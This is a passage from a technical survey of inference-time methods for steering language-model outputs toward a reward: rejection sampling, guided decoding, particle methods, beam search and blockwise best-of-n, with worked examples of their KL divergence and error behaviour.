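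KL divergence is therefore a poor predictor of how many draws it takes to sample from a particular tilt. The percentile tilt at λ = 11 and the earlier tilt that reveals a password 13% of the time both have a divergence of 1.40 nats, but an exact sample takes 11 draws for the first and about 129,000 for the second. Even getting within 0.05 of the password tilt would take at least 79,000 draws under any selection rule, because the sampler would have to reveal a password about 8% of the time and each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of containing one.

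### Unbounded rewards and long outputs

For rewards between 0 and R, the tilt amplifies an output's probability by at most e^(λR). Huang and colleagues give this limit as the number of draws that accept-reject needs, but it is a worst case. At λ = 11 on the percentile scale, the limit is about 60,000, while accept-reject actually needs 11 draws. The number needed approaches the limit when top-scoring outputs are extremely rare.

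If the reward is unbounded, there may be no fixed number of draws that is enough for an exact sample. For example, when rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the tilt's amplification grows without limit as the reward rises. Approximate sampling is still possible, but at λ = 3 the lower bound E_n stays above 0.05 until n reaches about 5,700.

Long sequences cause the same problem even when every token has a bounded reward, because amplification multiplies across tokens. With independent tokens, additive rewards and a maximum amplification of 1.1 per token, exact accept-reject takes about 14,000 draws for 100 tokens and 190 million for 200.

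A better proposal distribution can reduce the number of draws needed, because that number depends on how much the target amplifies probabilities relative to the proposal distribution. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) extends the analysis of truncated rejection sampling to proposals that depend on earlier draws, such as revised answers. If every draw comes fresh from the reference model and only complete outputs have rewards, a better acceptance rule won't help much. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm without information about partial outputs has a similar running time to rejection sampling on complete outputs.

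## Guiding a language model token by token

Guided decoding adjusts the probability of each token as the model writes, whereas rejection sampling has to wait for a complete output. The adjustments rely on estimates of how the finished text will turn out, which in practice contain errors and sometimes measure the wrong quantity.

### The exact next-token rule

Let s be a partial output, sa the same text with token a added, and π_ref(s) the probability that an output of the reference model begins with s. As before, V(s) is the average of exp(λr) over the reference model's completions of s. Adding up the tilted probabilities of all outputs that begin with s gives

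π_λ(s) = π_ref(s) · V(s) / Z(λ)

Dividing this expression for sa by the same expression for s gives the earlier next-token rule, now with its normalizing constant:

π_λ(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · V(sa) / V(s)

These probabilities add up to one because V(s) is the average of V(sa) over the reference model's next token.

Multiplying the rule over all the tokens of an output y gives the tilted distribution. The value in each numerator cancels the denominator of the next step, so only the first denominator and the value in the last numerator remain. The first is the value of the empty text, Z(λ), and the second is the value of the finished text, exp(λr(y)). The product is therefore π_ref(y) · exp(λr(y)) / Z(λ).

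In the earlier example with a maximum amplification of 1.1 per token, rejection sampling on complete outputs took about 190 million draws for 200 tokens. With exact values, a sampler can instead accept or reject each token separately, which takes an average of 1.1 proposals per token, or 220 in all. Rohatgi and colleagues prove more generally that the computation required grows with the output length times the largest amplification of any single token.

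### FUDGE: predicting whether a text will qualify

When the reward is the log-probability of a yes/no attribute, such as formality, and λ = 1, V(s) is simply the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a small classifier to predict this probability. The classifier is trained on every prefix of complete, labeled texts, so it learns to predict how a text will turn out as well as recognize what it already contains. During generation, *FUDGE* multiplies the model's probabilities for its 200 most likely next tokens by the classifier's predictions and rescales the results.

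In one test, GPT-2 Medium had to complete the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets with a line that scans, rhymes and ends a sentence. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, a fine-tuned model 21% and the unmodified model 0%. An exact sampler would always succeed, because the target distribution gives failures zero probability. FUDGE's total variation distance from the target, averaged over the prompts, is therefore at least 0.56. Classifier errors and the shortlist of tokens both contribute to this gap. Yang and Klein also assumed that meter, rhyme and sentence endings are independent so that they could combine three separate predictors, and this assumption may contribute too.

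Designers often want to strengthen such guidance. Yang and Klein point out that multiplying the classifier's log-odds by a constant would do so, but would depart from Bayes' rule, and they avoid it. Suppose that a text has a 10% chance of ending up with the attribute after token a and a 20% chance after token b. Conditioning on the attribute doubles the odds of b against a. Tripling the classifier's log-odds multiplies them by 11. No tilt on a yes/no reward, however large its weight, can more than double them, so the stronger guidance is aiming at some other distribution. (Guidance weights in image generators raise a similar problem.)

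### Expected reward in place of the average exponential

For a general reward, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a "prefix scorer" to estimate the average reward of a partial output's completions. They then multiply each next-token probability by the exponential of λ times that estimate. The exact rule instead averages the exponential of λ times each completion's reward. The two rules can give different results when the completions' rewards vary.

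Suppose that the reference model is equally likely to choose token a or token b. After a, the reward is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. After b, it is always 0.5. At λ = 10 the exact values are

V(a) = 0.1 · e^10 + 0.9 ≈ 2,204 and V(b) = e^5 ≈ 148

so the tilted distribution chooses a 94% of the time. Expected-reward guidance compares e^(10 × 0.1) ≈ 2.7 with e^(10 × 0.5) ≈ 148, and chooses a 2% of the time.

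| Weight λ | Exact tilt chooses a | Expected-reward guidance chooses a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 40% |
| 4.4 | 50% | 15% |
| 10 | 94% | 2% |

The two rules nearly agree at small λ, because little besides the average reward matters there. At larger λ, expected-reward guidance undervalues any token whose outcome varies, because the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials.

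The expected reward is the model's average reward if steering stops after the next token, while log V(s)/λ is the highest value of the KL-regularized objective J that a model can reach from s onward if steering continues. At λ = 10, each nat of KL divergence lowers J by 0.1. After token a, a steered model can raise its chance of success from 10% to almost 100% with about 2.3 nats of divergence. This lowers J by about 0.23 and leaves about 0.77, which is higher than the 0.5 available after token b.

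If the later tokens follow the exact rule, expected-reward guidance at λ = 10 reaches a mean reward of 0.51, compared with 0.97 for the exact tilt. Its equivalent weight is only 2.3, and it takes 0.64 nats to reach a reward that an exact tilt reaches with 0.24. A designer might prefer a method that puts less weight on tokens with a small chance of a high reward, but the nominal weight of 10 is a poor guide to the sampler's behavior.

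Mudgal and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal for an objective defined one token at a time, and they acknowledge that this objective is more restrictive than the usual one for complete outputs. They also call one of their training methods CD-FUDGE, although it predicts the average reward rather than the probability of an attribute. The two differ when the reward is a log-probability. If half of a prefix's completions are safe with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.01, FUDGE's value is 0.5, while the exponential of the average log-probability is about 0.1.

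In their experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, token-by-token guidance toward longer responses achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL than three training methods, including reinforcement learning. When the goal was helpfulness and harmlessness, guidance improved little on those methods and did worse than best-of-n. Inaccurate predictions may be part of the reason. On pairs of complete responses held out from training, the prefix scorers agreed with human preferences about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for a reward model of the same size, and unfinished responses are presumably harder to score.

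### Low temperature in place of the power distribution

When the reward is the model's own log-probability, the tilted distribution is called the power distribution, because it raises each complete output's probability to the power α = 1 + λ. The substitute described earlier, lowering the sampling temperature to 1/α, takes less compute and applies the power to each next-token probability instead.

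Suppose the model chooses token a with probability 0.6 and token b with probability 0.4. Six equally likely continuations follow a, and only one follows b. With α = 2, the outputs that begin with a have a total weight of 6 × 0.1² = 0.06, and the single output that begins with b has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16. The power distribution therefore gives b a probability of 73%. Low-temperature sampling squares the token probabilities instead, which gives weights of 0.36 and 0.16, so it chooses b only 31% of the time. It favors a even though each complete output that starts with a is less likely than the one that starts with b.

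Tomihari and Sato give the exact size of this error. Let H_α(a) be the Rényi entropy of the continuations after a, a measure of how spread out they are:

H_α(a) = 1/(1 − α) · log Σ_z P(z | a)^α

where z runs over the continuations. The odds of a against b under the power distribution equal the odds at low temperature multiplied by

exp( (1 − α) · (H_α(a) − H_α(b)) )

In the example, H_2(a) = log 6 and H_2(b) = 0, so the factor is 1/6. Low-temperature sampling gives odds of 2.25 to 1 in favor of a, while the power distribution gives 0.375 to 1. Low-temperature sampling is exact when the continuations of every candidate token are equally spread out, because the factor is then 1.

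*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) approximates the power distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs no value function. In its simplest form, the sampler picks a random position in a complete text and has the model rewrite everything after it. If the new text is at least as probable as the old one, the sampler keeps it. Otherwise, it keeps the new text with probability (p_new/p_old)^(α−1) and reverts to the old text the rest of the time. In the two-token example, the sampler accepts every proposed move from a to b but only one in four from b to a. The model proposes b 40% of the time and a 60%, so moves in the two directions balance when the text begins with b 73% of the time, as the target requires.

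Karan and Du report that single samples from this procedure are about as good on reasoning tasks as those from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes better, without any training or external reward. But the procedure is exact only after enough rewrites, and it can take a long time to move between very different solutions. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the computation to cutting the text at uniformly random positions. It finds that the power distribution differs from the model's own distribution mainly at a few clustered points where the next token is uncertain. Its sampler concentrates on those points because rewriting elsewhere wastes compute. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) addresses the slow movement by adding a second sampler at a lower power, which moves between solutions more easily. The two samplers sometimes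 swap texts, so the high-power one can jump to a solution it would rarely have reached alone.

### Small errors in the values add up

Even a designer who estimates the right quantity has to estimate it imperfectly. Write V̂ for the estimated value function. Guided decoding divides by the total

N(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a | s) · V̂(sa)

to make the next-token probabilities sum to one. For the true value function, N(s) equals V(s), which is why the factors cancel over a whole output. If N(s) and V̂(s) differ, each token leaves behind a factor of V̂(s)/N(s), and these factors multiply.

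Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the reference model writes a random string of a's, b's and c's, and the target is the same distribution conditioned on having no c's. The true value of a partial string depends only on its length and on whether it contains a c. The estimated value is exact unless the last letter is a, when it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε. A sampler that uses this estimate chooses a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) at each step instead of 1/2. Over H letters, the expected number of a's rises by about εH/4, while its standard deviation is about √H/2. The total variation distance from the target therefore grows like ε√H until it approaches 1.

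With ε = 0.1, no estimate is more than 10% too high, but the total variation distance is still about 0.19 at 100 letters, 0.55 at 1,000 and 0.98 at 10,000. The KL divergence from the target grows in proportion to length and is 0.11, 1.1 and 11 nats at those three lengths.

A one-step delay in the value estimate can be worse. In a second example, the reference model writes random bits, and the target makes each bit a 1 with probability 73%. The estimated value of a string is the true value of the string without its last bit. This estimate is within a factor of two of the truth, but it is the same for both choices of the next bit, so it cancels when the sampler rescales the probabilities. The sampler therefore returns the unmodified reference distribution, which is about 12 nats from the target at 100 bits. Real scorers could easily have such a delay, since a wrong step in a calculation may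 become obvious only on the next line.

These errors do not accumulate if V̂ is the exact value function of some other reward, because N(s) then equals V̂(s) at every step. The sampler draws from the distribution tilted by that other reward, so its error is no more than the difference between the two tilts. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest this may explain why value functions derived implicitly from a model's own probabilities seem to guide generation better than separately trained ones.

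### A sampler that can backtrack

The delayed estimate in the second example says nothing about the next bit, but it does carry information about the previous one. Rohatgi and colleagues' sampler, VGB, uses this kind of information by sometimes deleting the last token. From a partial output s, it moves to sa with probability proportional to π_ref(a | s) · V̂(sa), or back to the text without its last token with probability proportional to V̂(s). (It also stays put half the time, for technical reasons.)

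This restores the target because the sampler walks randomly on a tree of partial outputs, where the link between s and sa has weight π_ref(sa) · V̂(sa). At each point, the sampler chooses a link with probability proportional to its weight, so in the long run it visits each point in proportion to the total weight of that point's links. A complete output y has only one link, and if the sampler uses the true reward at the end, that link has weight π_ref(y) · exp(λr(y)). If the walk is at a complete output after running long enough, that output is a sample from the exact tilt. Errors in the intermediate estimates affect only how long the walk takes.

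If every estimate is within a constant factor of the truth, about H² steps are enough for one run of the walk on a text of H tokens, ignoring logarithmic factors. The run may end at an unfinished text, and restarting when it does raises the guaranteed total to about H³ steps. A known modification lowers this total to H², which for 1,000 tokens is still a thousand times as many steps as plain guided decoding.

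The guarantee also depends on where the estimates are accurate. Designers usually train V̂ on the reference model's own samples, but Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a small average error on those samples is not enough for any sampler guided only by V̂. The target may concentrate on prefixes that the reference model almost never writes, where the training data contain little information about V.

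In the experiments, VGB stops at the first complete output it reaches, which saves time but isn't covered by the theorem. That output still follows the tilted distribution if the value estimates are exact, but it may not if they have errors. For example, suppose outputs are two tokens long and the estimate after first token a is three times too high, while all the others are exact. Plain guided decoding triples the odds that the output starts with a. VGB multiplies those odds by 1.5 if it stops at the first complete output, and leaves them correct if it runs the full walk.

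The practical version nonetheless came closer to the target than plain guidance in most tests. On the three-letter task with trained value functions, its KL divergence from the target was lower, and its advantage grew as the strings lengthened from 5 to 10 letters. In another task, which imitated delayed feedback, a partial string could lose every valid completion, but this was hard to learn to detect until the next bit was added. VGB found valid strings faster on this task, even in wall-clock time, once the value function had learned to detect the failures that were already visible.

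The results with language models are more modest. Rohatgi and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, write test cases for a Python function. By their measure, the error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 70 for VGB and 92 for plain guidance, a difference of about two standard errors. The two samplers were about equal in the types of objects they used and in the variety of their test cases. The researchers also had the model write 32-token sentences without the letter e, using a value function that checked for the letter and multiplied the result by a constant for each remaining token. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, rated VGB's sentences more coherent than those from plain guidance over a wide range of that constant.

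### Particle methods

Instead of backtracking, a sampler can write several texts in parallel and reallocate effort among them. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, keep K partial outputs, called particles, and extend each one by guided decoding. Each step multiplies a particle's weight by

N(s) / V̂(s)

which is the inverse of the factor that guided decoding leaves behind. From time to time the sampler resamples: it draws K particles from the current set in proportion to their weights, so that promising texts multiply and poor ones disappear. The last step uses the true reward, and the sampler returns one finished text, drawn in proportion to the final weights.

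In the three-letter example with ε = 0.1, guided decoding chooses a with probability 0.524. The next step multiplies the particle's weight by 0.955 if the last letter was a and by 1.05 if it was b, so probability times weight is 1/2 for both letters. As the number of particles goes to infinity, the distribution of the returned text approaches the tilted distribution however bad the estimates are, as long as they never rule out an output that the target allows.

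With a single particle, the procedure is ordinary guided decoding. If the particles come from the unguided reference model and the sampler weights them only at the end, it is soft best-of-n. The earlier bound for soft best-of-n therefore applies, with the guided sampler in place of the reference model. Under this bound, 100 particles are enough to bring the error below 0.1 nats for 1,000 letters, but guaranteeing the same error for 10,000 letters takes tens of billions. Resampling during generation is meant to prevent this growth by correcting the drift before it builds up.

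But reweighting cannot recover a branch that no particle entered. In the earlier example, the exact tilt at λ = 10 chooses token a 94% of the time. If expected-reward guidance chooses the first token instead, each particle chooses a with probability 0.018. A particle that chooses a ends up with about 811 times the weight of one that chooses b, but often no particle chooses a.

| Particles | Outputs that start with a |
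|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 100 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 93% |
| Exact tilt | 94% |

Misleading guidance can be worse than no guidance. Sampling ten particles from the unguided reference model and weighting them by the exponential of their rewards returns an output that starts with "a" 39% of the time. Resampling after the first token would not help here either, because the particles all have equal weights until the outcome reveals the error.

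Zhao and colleagues also measured how far guided decoding is from its target. They tested small language models on three tasks: writing toxic stories, writing one-star product reviews, and generating 15 tokens that lead into a given 10-token ending. The table gives the KL divergence of plain guided decoding from the target, in nats, for four ways of learning the value function.

| Training method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Leading into a given ending |
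|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: match the target's distribution of partial texts | 1.11 | 0.55 | 23.9 |
| Soft Q-learning: make each value match the average of the next ones | 1.52 | 0.94 | 31.4 |
| SIXO: tell the target's partial texts from the reference model's | 1.71 | 0.73 | 20.3 |
| FUDGE: predict the outcome from each partial text | 3.24 | 1.01 | 60.9 |

With the same target and decoding rule, errors can thus differ by a factor of three depending only on how the value function was trained. The third task is hard because the text has to reach exact words, and even the best of these methods has a divergence of 20 nats from its target over 15 tokens. FUDGE had the largest divergence on every task, possibly because it learns from the reference model's completions, in which the desired outcome may be rare.

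Measuring these divergences requires log Z, which is normally unavailable. The average weights of the particles give an unbiased estimate of Z, but the log of that estimate is too low on average. Zhao and colleagues obtain an estimate of log Z that is too high on average by including one exact sample from the target among the particles. Rejection sampling can supply this sample if the target is not too rare. The gap between the two averages is at least the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the particle sampler and the target, so it also bounds how far the sampler is from the target.

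They used these bounds on a harder version of the toxicity task, which accepted only stories to which a classifier gave a more than 99% probability of being toxic. Finding one by rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws. Drawing particles from the reference model and weighting them only at the end generally produced none. Resampling guided by a learned value function eventually brought the particles close to the exact target. Also using the value function to choose the tokens achieved this with orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling then made no noticeable difference.

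## Beam search and selection at intermediate steps

Beam search, like the particle methods in the previous section, extends several partial outputs in parallel. It keeps those with the highest scores instead of choosing at random, so it searches for one good output rather than sampling from a target distribution.

### How the search proceeds

The designer picks a width W, the number of partial outputs to keep. At each step, the algorithm

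- extends every survivor, either with each token in the vocabulary or with M continuations drawn from the model;
- scores all the extended candidates;
- keeps the W highest-scoring ones, whichever survivors they came from.

It stops when the top candidate is a complete output, and returns that candidate.

Translation systems traditionally used the log-probability of the text so far as the score. The width of the search can change which output it returns. In the earlier example, token a has probability 0.6 and six equally likely continuations, while token b has probability 0.4 and only one. A search of width 1, known as greedy decoding, keeps a and returns an output with probability 0.1. A search of width 2 keeps both tokens and returns the output that starts with b, which has probability 0.4.

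Systems for mathematical reasoning usually take larger steps, such as a line or a paragraph of a solution. They score candidates with a process reward model, which is trained to evaluate unfinished solutions. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form, in which the language model writes M next steps for each of K partial solutions and the search keeps the K highest-scoring of the K × M candidates. A candidate's score may be the sum of the process reward model's scores for all the steps so far, as in one version in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), or only the latest score.

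A search that tries every token has to include log π_ref in the score, or it would ignore the reference model. A search that samples its candidates from the reference model can score them by estimated reward alone, because likely continuations are already drawn more often. This second search has no λ to set, so the beam width and the number of draws determine how strongly it steers.

### The mode and the sample

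Suppose a search ranks complete outputs by log π_ref(y) + λr(y). This score equals log π_λ(y) + log Z, and Z is the same for every output, so the highest-scoring output is the mode (the most probable output) of the tilted distribution π_λ. Sampling from π_λ almost never returns the mode when texts are long, because even the most probable long text has a very low probability.

Inside the maximization, λ is an exchange rate: one unit of reward is worth λ nats of log-probability. At λ = 5, the search prefers an output with one more unit of reward unless that output is more than e^5, or 148, times less likely under the reference model. This rate doesn't limit how far the result lies from the reference model. A search without random steps always returns the same output y*, so its KL divergence from the reference model is

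KL = log( 1/π_ref(y*) )

which is the surprisal of y*. For a 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of one half, that is 139 nats.

This divergence remains even when λ is zero. The tilt is then the reference model itself, but the search returns only the model's most probable output. That output's surprisal is the smallest KL from the reference model that any deterministic search can have. Raising λ can only increase this KL, because the search then accepts less probable outputs if they have higher reward.

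Suppose a model has a million equally likely outputs and the reward is each output's percentile, on a scale from 0 to 1. At any positive λ, the search returns the top-ranked output, with a divergence of 13.8 nats from the model. The tilt at λ = 0.1 has a mean percentile of 0.508 and a divergence of 0.0004 nats.

The search and the tilt optimize the same objective. For a sampler that always returns y, the KL-regularized objective J is r(y) + β log π_ref(y), which is β times the search's score. The mode y* is therefore the best choice for a sampler that can return only one output. By the regret identity, its value of J is still β · log(1/π_λ(y*)) lower than the tilt's. This gap is small only if the tilted distribution puts most of its probability on y*, as it might for a short factual answer.

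### Empty translations

*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) presents an exact algorithm for finding a translation model's most probable output. Adding a token always lowers a text's probability, so the algorithm can abandon any partial translation already less probable than the best complete one found so far. In a test on 2,169 English sentences with a standard English–German model of the time, the most probable output was often empty.

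| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

In Stahlberg and Byrne's experiments, beam search produced usable translations only because it usually failed to find the mode, the model's most probable translation. A beam of 100 took ten times as long as a beam of 10 and still missed the mode for 53.6% of sentences, while BLEU fell because the translations became too short. For source sentences longer than 40 tokens, the mode was almost always empty. On a subset of the sentences, exact search restricted to the length that beam search had chosen had the same BLEU as beam search, so the main problem was the mode's length.

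*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows that a perfectly trained model can have this problem too. Suppose a fraction ε of the training examples are bad outputs, spread evenly over ten texts, and the rest are spread evenly over N good ones. Each bad text has probability ε/10 and each good one (1 − ε)/N. If N is 20, as for a short sentence, a good text is the mode as long as ε is below one third. If N is 2^100, as it might be for the abstract of a scientific paper, ε has to be below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion were bad in that second case, sampling would return a bad text about once in a trillion draws, but an exact search for the mode would return one every time.

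They also searched for the exact modes of LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, on 1,000 prompts. The mode was empty for 70.7% of the prompts, compared with 16% and 7.7% for two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. In the original model, prompts with a single factual answer were the most likely to have a non-empty mode.

Sampling is vulnerable to a different kind of noise. If each word of a 100-word story has a 10% chance of a spelling error, a sampled story has ten errors on average and is free of them only about once in 38,000 draws. The most probable story has none. (The paper gives the chance of an error-free story as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but 0.9^100 is about 0.00003.)

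Adding a reward for good outputs may not stop the search from returning a bad one. Suppose a model returns an empty translation once in 10,000 draws and a good translation otherwise. There are many good translations, and the most probable has probability e^(−30). Good translations have a reward of 1 and the empty one has a reward of 0. The empty translation scores log(1/10,000), or −9.2, and the most probable good translation scores λ − 30, so the search returns the empty translation until λ exceeds 20.8. Sampling from the tilted distribution at λ = 10 returns it only about once in 220 million draws.

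### Wider beams on a tuned model

An algorithm can search for the tilt's mode by ranking partial outputs on log π_ref(s) + log V(s), where V is the value function. By the formula for π_λ(s) in the previous section, this ranks them by their probability under the tilt. The probabilities of a model trained to match the tilt give the same ranking. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this equivalence in *From r to Q* for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Beam search on the DPO model's probabilities is then a search for high reward with a penalty on text that is improbable under π_ref.

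A test of this method used a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarizes Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. A beam of width 5 raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15% over the model without search. Wider beams made the summaries far longer and lowered the win rate again, even though GPT-4 tends to favor long answers. The same thing happened with the training weight held fixed, so that weight alone doesn't determine how strongly the final system optimizes.

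Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to overoptimization of the learned reward, whose scaling laws are covered in a later section. The longer texts fit this explanation, since likelihood search with wide beams makes translations shorter. But likelihood search can also produce repetitive text, in which each repeated token is nearly certain and barely lowers the text's likelihood, so repetition may have contributed.

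### Selection in blocks

Many systems select among blocks of tokens and keep only one candidate at each step. Blockwise best-of-n draws n continuations of a fixed length, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats until the text ends. With n = 4 and eight blocks, the model generates as many tokens as it would for four complete outputs, but the sampler selects eight times instead of once.

Beirami and colleagues bound the KL divergence of this procedure with the chain rule. Write b_k for the k-th block and s_k for the text before it. The log ratio of an output's new probability to its old one is the sum of the log ratios of its blocks, so

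KL(μ‖π_ref) = Σ_k E_μ[ KL( μ(b_k | s_k) ‖ π_ref(b_k | s_k) ) ]

Given the text so far, choosing each block is ordinary best-of-n, so its divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. The total divergence is at most this bound times the expected number of blocks. For best-of-4, the bound is log 4 − 3/4, or 0.636 nats, for one block and 5.09 nats for eight. Best-of-n on complete outputs has the same 5.09-nat bound when n is about 440.

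The bound holds however the designer obtains the scores, but the actual divergence can be lower. Short sampled blocks are often identical, which lowers the divergence for the reason given in the section on best-of-n. When each block is a single token and one of two possible tokens has a probability of 90%, for example, the divergence of best-of-4 is 0.10 nats if the common token scores higher and 0.22 if the rare one does. The formula gives 0.64.

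Maximum amplification compounds even faster. Each selection can make a block up to four times as likely, so eight selections can make an output up to 4^8 = 65,536 times as likely. If a class of outputs has a one-in-a-million probability, best-of-4 on complete outputs returns it at most four times in a million, but the blockwise version can return it up to 6.6% of the time if the scores favor it at every step. By a similar count, a beam search of width W with M draws per survivor over T steps makes no output more than W · M^T times as likely.

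Compounding also increases reward substantially when the scores are reliable. Suppose an output has eight independent blocks and its reward is the sum of the block rewards, which are normally distributed with equal variance. The table gives the mean reward in standard deviations of the whole output's reward.

| Sampler | Tokens written, in complete outputs | Mean reward | KL (nats) | Maximum amplification |
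|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4, complete outputs | 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 4 |
| Best-of-4 in each block | 4 | 2.91 | 5.09 | 65,536 |
| Best-of-440, complete outputs | 440 | 3.00 | 5.09 | 440 |
| Exact tilt with the same reward as blockwise best-of-4 | – | 2.91 | 4.24 | unlimited |

Blockwise selection with n = 4 achieves almost as much reward as best-of-440 with less than a hundredth of the tokens. Its equivalent weight is 2.8 times that of best-of-4 on complete outputs, so a designer who thinks of both as "best-of-4" would considerably underestimate how strongly blockwise selection steers the output.

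In practice, the saving is smaller. Mudgal and colleagues rewarded a model for long responses and found that blockwise selection with n = 6 gave about the same length and KL as ordinary best-of-n with n = 50, though the KL values they plotted for both methods were upper bounds. They summarize the saving as up to tenfold. Blockwise selection also lets a system show text to the user after one block instead of after n complete answers. For helpfulness and harmlessness, and for summary quality, it achieved a worse trade-off between win rate and KL than best-of-n.

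Their results also got worse with shorter blocks. One reason may be that best-of-n, unlike the tilt, always takes the higher-scoring continuation, however small the difference. If only the first of eight blocks affects the true reward and the scorer's small errors determine which continuation is chosen in the other seven, those seven selections can add 4.5 nats of KL without increasing the true reward. The plotted bound may also exaggerate the decline, since it overstates the KL most when blocks are short.

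Comparisons at equal n can make blockwise selection look more efficient than it is. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that selecting among four candidates for each 16-token block gave a higher worst-case reward than best-of-16 on complete 256-token responses. But the upper bound on KL divergence from the reference model is 10.2 nats for sixteen such selections and only 1.8 nats for best-of-16. The result shows that blockwise selection used less computation, but not that it gives a higher reward at the same KL divergence.

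Selection effects can still compound when each block is sampled from a tilted distribution instead of chosen by best-of-n. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) gives each new block a target probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(λr), where r is the score of the response so far. Within a block, only differences between the candidates' scores matter. If r is a running total, those differences add up to the reward of the whole output, so that reward is counted once. If r is a separate score for each new block, on a scale from 0 to R, each block can change the relative odds of two continuations by a factor of up to e^(λR), and eight blocks can change them by up to e^(8λR). The method also limits the number of draws per block and takes the best candidate when none is accepted, so a low limit makes it similar to blockwise best-of-n.

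### How scoring errors limit the width

Every selection favors candidates whose scores are too high. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, use this effect to estimate how many candidates a search can usefully compare. In their model, one of n candidates is correct, and its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ. The scorer adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each. The best score among the n − 1 wrong candidates is then inflated by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)), while the correct candidate's score has no such bonus. Setting the bonus equal to Δ gives

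n̂ = 1 + exp( Δ²/(2σ²) )

When Δ equals σ, n̂ is 2.6. At 2σ it is 8.4, and at 3σ it is 91. In the experiments, a beam search of width k generates k continuations for each of its k survivors, or k² candidates in total. The predicted maximum width is therefore the square root of n̂, rounded down, which is 1, 2 and 9 in these three cases.

They tested beam widths from 1 to 4 on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, using three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The two scorers were perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is under the model that generated it, and a process reward model trained on mathematics.

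| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward, width 1 | Process reward, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

Beam search improved accuracy with the process reward model as scorer, but with perplexity it either didn't help or reduced accuracy. The standard errors are large (3.4 points for Llama with perplexity at width 4), so the declines are less certain than the gains. Accuracy with the process reward model was highest at the largest width tested, so the experiment doesn't show where widening that search starts to lower accuracy.

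The formula is a weak explanation for the declines. At n̂, the correct candidate's expected score equals that of the best wrong one, but choosing the top score can still be much better than choosing at random. With Δ = σ and four candidates, which is more than n̂, the top-scoring candidate is correct about 55% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. And if each draw has a fixed chance of being correct and the noise is independent and normal, enlarging the pool never makes selection worse, because a higher score always makes a candidate more likely to be correct.

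A drop in accuracy below that of a single sample therefore suggests systematic scoring errors, such as high scores for fluent but wrong reasoning. Dalal and colleagues' case study of Mistral on biology questions fits this explanation. In 25 cases where width 1 gave the right answer and width 4 a wrong one, the wrong solution consistently had the better perplexity score. In 44% of the selections, the top two scores were less than 0.1 apart, so small errors could easily decide which solution was selected. The researchers recommend checking these margins, comparing width 2 with width 1 on a small set of questions, and improving the scorer before widening the beam.

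Park and colleagues find that process reward models often overestimate the chance of success, especially for weak language models and hard problems. Beam search uses only the ranking of the candidates, so these errors do harm only when they differ between candidates enough to change that ranking. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compared scorers using the same language model and a beam width of 4. With 12 continuations per survivor, its own process reward model outperformed one trained only on final outcomes by 4.9% on two sets of mathematics problems, and a third scorer did substantially worse.

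Pruning based on such errors can cancel the benefit of a larger search. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), guided search outperformed repeated sampling from the unguided model at small sample sizes, by more than 20% in one comparison, but repeated sampling improved faster as the sample size grew. In another comparison, repeated sampling overtook guided search at 4 samples and led by about 20% at 32. The gap was wider on harder problems. Repeated sampling keeps every attempt, whereas a search that has dropped all the promising partial solutions can't recover them.

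### Exponential width with exact values

Beam search can fail even with a perfect value function. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the reference model writes H random bits. The reward is 1 if the first bit is 0 and the second half is all zeros, 1/2 if the first bit is 1, and 0 otherwise. The weight is λ = (H − 2) log 2, which is 12.5 for H = 20.

At H = 20, a partial string of at most ten bits has a value of about 257 if it begins with 0 and 512 if it begins with 1. After ten bits, 512 strings begin with 1, and they all rank above every string that begins with 0. A beam of width 512 or less therefore drops every string that could still receive the full reward and returns one with a reward of 1/2. The width needed to avoid this grows like 2^(H/2) and exceeds 500 trillion at H = 100.

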